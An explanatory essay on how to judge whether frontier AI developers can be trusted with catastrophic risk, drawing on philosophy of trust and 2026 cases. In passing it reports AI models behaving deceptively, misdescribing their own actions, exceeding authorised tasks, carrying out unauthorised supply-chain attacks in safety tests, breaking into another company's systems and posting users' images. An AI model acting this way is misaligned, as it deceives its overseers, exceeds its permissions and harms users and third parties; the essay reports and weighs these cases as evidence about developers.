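# Judging whether an AI developer can be trusted with catastrophic risk

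## What does it mean to ask whether an AI company can be trusted?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI executives in 2021 and makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, xAI (the maker of Grok, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), the French company Mistral and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also train large models. Executives at some of these companies say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Their companies continue to build it, and they ask employees, customers, investors, governments and the public to trust them to handle the danger well.

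In September 2026 OpenAI faced a decision for which that acceptance matters. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. The model had also become more capable at complex tasks and less prone to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", and the company shelved the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes that OpenAI will look for the cause of the problem and still build later versions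 of GPT-6 on the same base model.

OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged that the model fell short of it, and outsiders learned of the results mainly from what Jain told the Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI had judged the same results acceptable, few people outside the company could have contradicted it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." His reasons were that developers run models internally with safeguards off and before much safety testing, so the test results they publish may not reflect how they actually use the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan did not cite a specific case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards in tests that ended with the models breaking into other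 companies' systems.

### Who trusts, whom, and with what

Philosophers commonly treat trust as a relation with three parts, in which someone trusts someone else with something. "Anthropic is trustworthy" and "OpenAI is not" are therefore incomplete until the speaker says who is trusting the company and with what. Changing any of the three parts can change whether the claim is true.

A law firm may have good reason to trust an AI developer with its clients' documents. It has a contract, it can sue or move to a competitor, and the developer loses business if a leak comes to light. None of these protections carries over to a decision to train a more dangerous model. The people at risk have no contract with the developer, the developer may profit from going ahead, and a bad enough mistake would leave no survivors to compensate.

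The skills differ as well. Data protection is an established field, but nobody has yet shown how to keep control of an AI system much more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he believed his company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for solving alignment (making an AI system act as people intend) in superintelligent systems. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A reader who believes Hubinger can credit Anthropic with good intentions and still decline to trust it with that task, because by his account it does not yet have a plan for doing it.

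The answer also depends on which people in the company are meant. A company consists of executives who make the final decision, researchers who may disagree with them, a board, and owners who can change. Trusting a developer's safety researchers does not give someone a reason to trust the people who can overrule them, and trust in the current managers does not automatically extend to their successors.

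### The risks, the documents and the outside testers

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders did not sign it. Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* reports that Yann LeCun, then a chief scientist at Meta, had said that most AI researchers responded to such prophecies by "face palming".

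Anthropic's chief executive has since listed more specific risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Economic disruption would count as catastrophic only if it were extreme. OpenAI said in a report quoted by Engadget that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Most of the recent warnings come from these two companies, and there is less on record from Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers.

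Developers describe their precautions mainly in two documents, the safety framework and the system card. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The developer then tests, for example, how much a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and compares the results with its framework to decide which safeguards the model needs. When it releases the model, it publishes a system card that reports the tests, risks and safeguards. The same company therefore writes the rules, runs most of the tests and reports the results.

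Some testing is done outside the company, for example by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models from several developers, in some cases before release. AISI put GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, through simulated cybersecurity work and counted how often it carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test therefore showed what the model did without permission as well as what it was capable of. AISI cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use and that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour.

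METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. It also investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator for the industry. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), sceptics object that METR has financial and personal ties to Anthropic. A person who relies on an evaluator instead of a developer still has to specify who is trusting the evaluator, and to do what.

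### What hangs on the answer

An applicant for a job at an AI developer has to decide before seeing most of the evidence. Jacob Coxon had seen that evidence during three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In September 2026 he resigned and wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first. Unlike Coxon, Marks is staying because, TheWrap reports, he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely.

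The applicant's choice also affects the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them it was why they chose Anthropic. This depends on candidates being able to tell real precautions from ones that are only advertised. If they can't, companies can attract them with advertising alone.

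Customers have narrower immediate concerns, which are whether the product works, keeps their data private and stays within its instructions. These are real concerns, since OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget. Customers can learn a good deal about such matters from experience, but little about how the company will treat its next and more capable model, which their payments help to fund.

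Investors had to judge whether Anthropic could be trusted in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public and raised $81.3 billion. On the eve of trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement headed "MisAnthropic", which said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of at least 80 signatories, urged potential investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond. In his essay at the end of the month, Amodei admitted "many mistakes" but said the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

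Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes a filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic presented a "virtuous cycle", with each version of Claude helping to build the next. For shareholders, this is a competitive advantage. The critics call it recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, and fear that it will advance too fast for humans to control. Shareholders therefore want the company to avoid causing a disaster, but without sacrificing too much profit, and these aims may conflict. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The aims did not obviously conflict that day, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a longer delay.

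Legislators have to decide how much to leave to the companies' discretion and how far to take their advice about the law itself, since the developers are among the main sources of proposals. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has asked for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and regulators with the power to block a model's training or release. Distrust of the developers does not settle whether a legislator should want more law or less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is currently winning. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has a similar suspicion but objects to the push for oversight. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, and warns that a slowdown could preserve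 the leaders' advantage, Olson reports. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press, for *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the company had called for regulation for several years.

Members of the public have the least say. They have no agreement with the company, and those who have never used a chatbot are as exposed to a catastrophe as its biggest customers. They can vote, protest or refuse to buy its products, but they cannot opt out of the risk.

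### How much people trust the companies, and how much they should

Most US adults express little trust in AI companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,119 US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September, was closer to the subject of catastrophe. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That wording is still broad enough to cover job losses and fraud as well as mass death.

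Polls on trust in AI are hard to compare because they ask about different groups and do not always specify what those groups are being trusted to do. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses that use AI, including banks and shops, and found that 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) did not specify a task.

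Using a product is a poor measure of trust in its maker. In the Pew Research Center survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 59% lacked confidence that the industry would act responsibly. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must belong to both groups. They can rely on a chatbot to answer a question and doubt the industry behind it without contradicting themselves.

None of these figures measures how much trust the companies deserve. Respondents can misjudge a company, and few have seen the evidence that would show whether it is careful or reckless. Pew's 59% is the same as in 2024, but over those two years the share without confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Both groups were judging the same industry over the same period, so political allegiance probably explains part of the change.

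Judging how much trust an AI developer deserves requires looking at what it says, what it does and what constrains it. Its statements include safety frameworks, system cards and executives' essays, and its actions include releases, delays and how it assigns staff and money. A constraint is anything that would keep the company on a course even if its managers came to prefer another, such as a law, a contract, or a board that can dismiss them.

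Anthropic's announcement of 30 November contained material of each kind. Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely, which is a statement. Delaying the start of training from November to January and reassigning more than 100 employees to safety work are conduct. The regulator he asked lawmakers to empower would be a constraint.

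## Can a company be trusted, or only relied on?

If a law forces a developer to delay a model, people have a reason to count on the delay, whatever they think of the developer. Philosophers call this reliance and distinguish it from trust. Reliance means acting on the expectation that someone or something will behave in a certain way, for whatever reason. Trust is reliance that also credits the other party with suitable motives or commitments, so that failure counts as a betrayal. Katherine Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, gives the example of a camper who relies on a tent to keep her dry. If it leaks, she has no cause to resent the tent, though she might resent the person who promised to mend it.

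Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that could help people make biological weapons, and promises not to release it until its safeguards work. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the developer lacks adequate safeguards. A teacher who has never used the company's products hears of the promise and wonders whether to trust it. Philosophers and management researchers disagree about what would have to be true for her trust to be well placed.

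### Good will and self-interest

In *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article that started much of the modern debate, Annette Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits and not on any concern for them. On this view, to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not expect them to.

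The teacher's trust is then well placed only if the people who run the developer care, at least a little, whether she comes to harm. If only the fear of lawsuits keeps them from releasing the model, she can rely on the company but would be wrong to trust it. Baier allows that reliance and trust often mix. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoned food, and also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't reduce his profits. That condition matters little in a shop, where poisoning customers would lose the owner money, but it matters a good deal for the developer, because a promise to hold back a model makes a difference only when releasing it would be profitable.

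Baier also points out that people who entrust something to someone usually leave them some discretion over how to look after it. The developer's promise leaves it a lot of discretion, because "until its safeguards work" does not specify how often a safeguard may fail, or who decides. But a person can break trust by doing more than they were entrusted with. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. A developer that released its model early because it sincerely believed the world needed the model would be making the same mistake.

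The political scientist Russell Hardin set a lower standard for trust than good will. He held that one person trusts another when she believes that the other's interests include her own, usually because the other wants their relationship to continue, and he called this encapsulated interest. A developer could meet this standard without any kindness if it needed to keep the confidence of the people relying on it. A large business customer has leverage because it can take its money elsewhere. The teacher is not a customer, so the company has reason to consider her interests only as far as it needs something from people like her, such as their votes for lenient laws. The incentive also weakens as the stakes rise, because a company that expects one release to put it permanently ahead of its rivals has less reason to worry about future dealings with anyone.

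### What a promise adds

Hawley's own account of trust requires a commitment by the person trusted and leaves out motives, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. In one of her examples, a colleague reliably brings too much lunch to work. Someone could come to count on the leftovers, but the colleague has not committed to providing them and so betrays nobody by finishing the lunch.

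On this account, trust depends mainly on the developer's promise. Once the developer has promised to hold the model back, the teacher can trust it to do so, and her trust is well placed if it will, even if its main concern is its reputation. Motives still matter to some extent, since Hawley says that someone who follows a despot's good orders under duress is not showing trustworthiness. Nor would a developer be showing trustworthiness if it held its model back only because a regulator had locked up its servers.

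Hawley also distinguishes distrusting someone from merely not relying on them. A developer that has never promised to pause may be dangerous, and the teacher would be unwise to count on it to pause, but it would not betray her by releasing a model. A developer could therefore avoid the charge of untrustworthiness by promising nothing, which is awkward for anyone judging AI companies. Such a company fares worse on Baier's account, because people whose lives depend on its restraint are vulnerable to its indifference whether or not it has promised them anything.

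### Competence and evidence

A developer could mean well, make a clear promise and still release a dangerous model because it wrongly believed the safeguards worked. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed an account of trust in organisations that addresses this problem. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and named three qualities that make a party seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity.

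Ability, for the developer, includes knowing how to test a safeguard against people determined to get round it. Benevolence means wanting to do the other person some good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable, so consistency alone is not enough. A developer that had always followed the principle "never let a rival get ahead" would be consistent, but the teacher might not want to depend on that principle. In *Trust*, a later lecture, Baier also describes trust as including a belief in the other's competence as well as their good will. Trustworthiness, the set of qualities that make trust well placed, therefore covers competence, concern for those affected, and integrity.

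The teacher still has to find out whether the company has these qualities. Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, argues that a "blind rush to place more trust" would not help. In an interview for the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?* she says trustworthiness matters more than trust, which is only a response to it. The aim is to trust the trustworthy and mistrust the untrustworthy. A campaign to make the public more trusting could easily make things worse if the companies did not deserve that trust.

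O'Neill asks for claims that people can trace to a source, question and check. She does not ask for certainty, since anyone with a proof or a guarantee would have no need to trust. The teacher's trust would be well placed if the developer had said what it would count as a working safeguard, and if she, or someone she had good reason to believe, could examine the tests and question the people who ran them. Publishing more documents might not help. O'Neill observes that a flood of information can leave people more confused, and that reading the same claim in several newspapers does not make it more credible. She also doubts that audits help when they reward whatever is easy to measure.

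She treats deception, rather than secrecy, as what damages trust. A developer could withhold the details of a weapons test to avoid teaching someone how to build the weapon, without deceiving anyone. But it would be deceiving people if it ran ten tests, failed four, and published the six it passed as if they were the only ones it ran.

On all these accounts, the teacher should not trust a company that will break its promise, but the accounts differ on one that will keep it for the wrong reasons. A developer's leaders might, for example, be indifferent to the public but hold the model back because they would lose their biggest customers by releasing it. On Baier's account, the teacher can rely on this company but not trust it, and by the standard of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, it lacks benevolence. On Hardin's account, the customers can trust it. On Hawley's, the teacher can too, because the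 company has made a commitment and will meet it.

The model stays locked up in either case, but the teacher still has reason to care about motives. The best reason is that incentives and promises cover only the situations somebody foresaw. If the big customers leave, or begin to demand the dangerous model, the indifferent company loses its reason for restraint, while a company that cared about the danger itself would still have one. New models keep producing situations that nobody wrote a rule for, so motives are useful evidence about reliability even for someone who wants only reliable behaviour from the company.

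### Is a company the right kind of thing to trust?

Baier was writing about people, and good will is hard to ascribe to a corporation. Some people who work on AI safety have made a stronger objection in online arguments about Anthropic. They say that speaking of trusting or not trusting the company is a type error (a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object), because so many different people influence what it does. On this view, people who ask whether they can trust Anthropic are usually actually trying to decide whether to make it more powerful, for example by taking a job there.

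The reply is that a company still makes decisions, and outsiders can expect it to do what it has said or not. Those who give this reply accept that a company does not have a single mind, and that anyone who wants to predict its behaviour has to know its factions. But they think people can still judge whether its promises are credible. They add that trust in a group's members does not simply carry over to the group, so a company might be untrustworthy even if every director is trustworthy.

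In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. For example, suppose the developer with the dangerous model lets a committee of three decide whether to release it. The committee's rule is to release the model if the safeguards stop misuse and the model stays under human control, and otherwise to hold it back. The members vote as follows.

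| | Do the safeguards stop misuse? | Does the model stay under control? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Two of the three members think the safeguards work, two think the model is under control, and two think the company should not release it. If the company votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it releases a model that most of the committee wanted to hold back. If it votes directly on release, it holds the model back even though its official findings imply that it could release it.

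List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to act consistently cannot always follow the majority of its members on every question. It needs a procedure that will sometimes give it a position most of them reject. They regard a group that forms views and goals in this way, and acts on them, as an agent in its own right, and argue that it can bear responsibility for what it does. If they are right, the promise is the developer's own. It still binds the company after the executive who announced it leaves, and the teacher can hold the company to it without knowing how anyone on the committee voted.

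This example gives some support to both sides of the argument about type errors. The company has a position and acts on it, so the teacher has something to trust or distrust. But to predict whether the model will be released, she has to look inside the company and, in particular, know which question the committee will vote on. A friend's assurance that all three members are careful and honest would not let her predict the outcome.

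### Whether reliability is enough

Even if a company can act, people may not need to trust it in the full sense. Hawley accepts for the sake of argument that groups can act, but argues that people would lose very little if they described organisations only as reliable or unreliable.

Hawley begins with what groups say. A person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, which is why a lie is a betrayal. A spokesperson does not take on the same responsibility, because her job is to say what the organisation wants said, and nobody in the organisation may know whether its whole statement is true. Hawley suggests treating such a statement like a reading from a complex machine. The designers, operators and maintainers are answerable for keeping the machine accurate, though none of them is asserting what it displays. A system card fits this description well because many people contribute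 to it, and a reader mainly needs to know whether the process that produced it tends to produce true reports.

However, people resent companies in a way that they don't resent a faulty thermometer. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Morally Relevant Trust and Institutional Groups* uses the case of BP, whose Deepwater Horizon rig released over 130 million gallons of crude oil into the Gulf of Mexico, to examine whether it makes sense to speak of trusting such a company apart from the individuals in it. Hawley thinks that resentment should go to the individuals who designed, ran or oversaw the organisation, even if their names are unknown. A householder can resent whoever painted graffiti on her door, but she feels differently about the wind that blew litter into her garden. Sometimes an organisation misleads people because its staff are good at their jobs, as in a propaganda office, and those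 who set it up or keep it going may deserve the blame.

Other philosophers have defended the idea that groups can be trustworthy. Miranda Fricker, whom Hawley discusses, argues that a group can give the public its word if its members have jointly committed to being trustworthy. Some AI developers might claim to be such groups, since some of their staff joined because of the danger AI poses. Hawley objects that a group might be dependable because its employees follow good procedures, even if none of them has made such a commitment. Hawley also objects that a group whose members had agreed to deceive the public would surely count as untrustworthy, even though it never had a joint commitment to honesty to betray.

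Hawley calls her conclusion tentative, and she does not claim that groups cannot be trustworthy. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof to those who want to keep the idea, but argues that we can still distinguish trusting a group from relying on it.

One step in her argument is weaker for AI developers than for hospitals or courts. She says that individuals use the language of trustworthiness for the few respects in which one person owes it to another to be reliable. Institutions do not need this language, she argues, because the public can require them to be reliable in whatever respects matter. She adds that this holds at least for public institutions. AI developers are private companies, and the public can require things of them only under a law, a contract or a promise. The risk of mass death is a strong reason to create such obligations,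 but until they exist the teacher depends on what the company chooses to do, so its motives and promises matter more to her.

### Honest companies that misjudge the danger

Some of the people who object to talk of trusting Anthropic also have a worry that would remain even if every statement the company made were true. They think its leaders are much less worried than they should be that AI systems will turn out to be badly misaligned. Such leaders might read ambiguous evidence as reassuring and go on to build a more powerful model, without having lied to anyone.

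Suppose, for example, that a test produces a worrying result that is five times as likely if a model is seriously misaligned as if it is not. An executive who began with a 1% estimate that the model was misaligned should now put it at about 5%. A colleague who began at 30% should now put it at about 68%. If both would stop the project at 50%, the executive carries on and the colleague stops. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result and could report it honestly, and they disagree only because they began with different estimates.

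Honesty and sound judgement are separate things to look for. O'Neill's talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* breaks trustworthiness down into competence, honesty and reliability, and notes that people can have some of these without the others. She has honest and competent friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they are forgetful, and others who are confident that they can do things they can't. In her Reith Lectures, she says that people who honestly take on tasks beyond their competence are not deceivers, and that being misled by an honest mistake is not nearly as bad as being duped. That is true of wrong directions from a passer-by, but if a developer made an honest mistake about a model that could help to kill millions of people, its sincerity would not make the victims any better off.

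A candid system card is good evidence that a company is honest, but weaker evidence of what the company will do after an unclear result. To judge that, the teacher would want to know how likely the company's leaders think a catastrophe is, what result would change their minds, and whether anyone with a higher estimate has the power to stop them. Views can differ widely within one company, so a scientist as worried as Anthropic's Hubinger may have a different initial estimate of the risk from the executives who approve its releases.

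### Karnofsky's answer

Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin asked him whether people could trust Anthropic or any other AI company. Wiblin said many people felt duped by OpenAI and did not want that to happen again. He roughly estimated that OpenAI had lived up to perhaps 40% of its early promises.

Karnofsky declined to discuss OpenAI. He said he expects Anthropic to strike a better balance than others between winning and behaving well, a view that depends partly on his argument that someone will build the technology anyway. But he does not base this expectation on any single promise. If you trust a company because of its governance arrangements, or because you take its safety framework for an ironclad commitment, he said, you are "setting yourself up for disappointment". The field changes quickly,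 and a promise that seemed wise may later seem a mistake, at least to some. He therefore thinks companies are unwise to make ironclad promises, and said he would not make them if he ran one.

He offered two alternatives. The first is to look at everything a company has done, compare it with other companies that are trying to succeed, pay more attention to how its people have made decisions than to how they talk, and then make a bet. He told 80,000 Hours that he would take a potential recruit through about 20 things Anthropic had done that showed responsibility compared with its competitors. He said outsiders could do this from the news, though he admitted that knowing the founders extremely well gave him an advantage. The second alternative, for anyone not in a position to make that judgement, is not to trust any AI company. He said people can do a great deal for AI safety without trusting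 one.

Karnofsky has an obvious interest in a favourable verdict on Anthropic, and a stranger can't rely on his confidence in its founders. His advice about promises deserves more weight, because he is telling listeners not to rely on documents that his own employer publishes. But he did not mention that following this advice makes it harder to establish that a company has failed. Outsiders can point to a specific promise that was broken, whereas if they judge a company overall on 20 items, no fixed point marks failure and a supporter can answer each disappointment by citing the other 19. If companies took his advice and promised less, there would also be less to trust them to do, on Hawley's account of trust.

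His second alternative suits a researcher choosing an employer or a donor choosing a cause. The teacher can also decide not to trust any AI company, but that won't make her safer. If she then carries on as usual, this doesn't show that she trusts one, because, as O'Neill observes, what people do when they have no choice is poor evidence of trust.

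## What makes a company's conduct evidence of its priorities?

An act is evidence of good priorities only if a company with those priorities is more likely to do it than a company without them. If a company that cared mainly about winning would also have done all of the about 20 responsible acts on Karnofsky's list, the list gives a recruit no reason to think that Anthropic's priorities are any different.

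How far the recruit should change her mind depends on how much more likely a safety-first company is to act a certain way than a winning-first one. Suppose she begins by thinking that a developer is equally likely to be either kind, and then learns that it has published a safety framework. If 95% of safety-first companies and 90% of winning-first companies publish one (all figures here are invented), then among 100 companies of each kind, 185 would have a framework and 95 of those would be safety-first. Her estimate that the developer puts safety first should therefore rise from 50% to 51%. Suppose she instead learns that it gave up a profitable contract on principle, which 60% of safety-first companies and 30% of winning-first companies would do. Of the 90 companies that would do this, 60 are safety-first, so her estimate should rise to 67%.

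With the same figures, she would learn more from a missing framework than from a published one. Only 15 of the 200 companies would have no framework, and 5 of those would be good, so her estimate should fall to 33%.

It takes many common acts to provide much evidence. Twenty acts as common as publishing a framework would raise her confidence from 50% to about 75%, while two acts like giving up the contract would raise it to 80%. Both calculations assume that each act is independent evidence. If one motive, such as a wish to attract careful researchers, explains all 20 common acts, the other 19 add very little to the first.

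### Costly signals

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". A company that did the opposite could publish the same sentence without giving anything up. Political scientists study this problem in dealings between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, one paper in that field, starts from the point that people cannot credibly share what they privately know when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. One remedy is a costly signal, an act that a company with other priorities would have to give up too much to imitate.

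Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. They describe four mechanisms, which differ mainly in when the sender incurs the loss.

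| Mechanism | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Later, and repeatedly | Continuing to account for how it uses its AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

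Each mechanism has a weakness. A public promise constrains a company only if somebody will notice a breach and penalize the company for it. Money already spent on a testing facility shows that the company was willing to spend it, but the company can still ignore the test results. A company that commits to paying in instalments can stop, so outsiders have to keep checking that it pays. An interpretable model may also sell better, so a company with little interest in safety might still invest in one.

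The paper also compares OpenAI with Anthropic. In March 2023, OpenAI published a detailed system card for GPT-4, which was well received by researchers interested in the model's risks. The paper judges it less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the enormously popular release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its own model, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper classes the business Anthropic lost by waiting as an instalment cost, and says the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison became part of the 2023 dispute over the company's leadership.

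The two acts differ in how easily a rival could copy them. Any developer with a testing team can write a system card, and most leading developers now do, but few would let a competitor reach the market first. CSET warns, however, that signals can be noisy and audiences may misread them. Three decisions from 2026 are a good test of the theory, because in each a company gave something up and said it did so for safety or principle.

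### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. The department later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use the model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

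The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the safeguards. Amodei (2026) listed these threats on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" comply, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'*. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

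The contract was worth about a quarter of 1% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. But the loss a company expects when it acts is better evidence of its priorities than the loss it eventually suffers, and in February Anthropic could not be sure how far a designation would reach. A week later, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said that the vast majority of customers were unaffected, because the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), describes a continuing risk of legal trouble and disruption for companies that do have such contracts. That risk gives them a reason to avoid Claude.

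Anthropic could reverse its refusal at any time by accepting the department's terms, though it could not be sure that the department would then take it back. Each month it holds out is therefore a further sacrifice. It has gone to court instead. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government was still opposing a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

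Outsiders can check this case better than most because the government had strong reason to contradict Anthropic's account and both sides had to argue before judges. The government argued that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found this concern reasonable but did not dispute the California court's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive.

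A press story reposted by TechYes (2026) reported that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the terms Anthropic refused. If so, the refusal is unlike a safety framework, because companies facing a similar demand responded differently. The other two may still have cared about surveillance and autonomous weapons but thought existing law was protection enough.

The refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a serious loss to keep a limit they have set. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Amodei estimated that Anthropic accepted about 98 to 99% of the uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no* (2026). The dispute was over what a customer could do with Claude, and Anthropic did not have to give up building a more powerful model.

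### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI lost less by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than the word "shelving" suggests. It still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the news broke (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it called its most capable model for complex professional work (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so its customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

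The decision was also easy to reverse, because OpenAI kept the base model and could go on training it. Outsiders could check very little, because AISI's published figures were for the earlier model.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the same choice. Businesses pay for agents to complete tasks without supervision, and an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misdescribes what it did is a bad product. A company that cared only about sales might well have held it back too.

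OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is still some evidence of good priorities. The company was competing for business customers with Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and the model was better than its predecessor at long and difficult tasks. A more reckless company might have released it with a warning. But if, say, 80% of good companies and 60% of bad ones would have shelved it, someone who began with a 50% belief that OpenAI was good should raise that only to 57%.

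### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

The six-week delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its next model's alignment and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei also announced a trial in which the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants legislators to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the trial's wait is less than a quarter as long as the one he wants in law.

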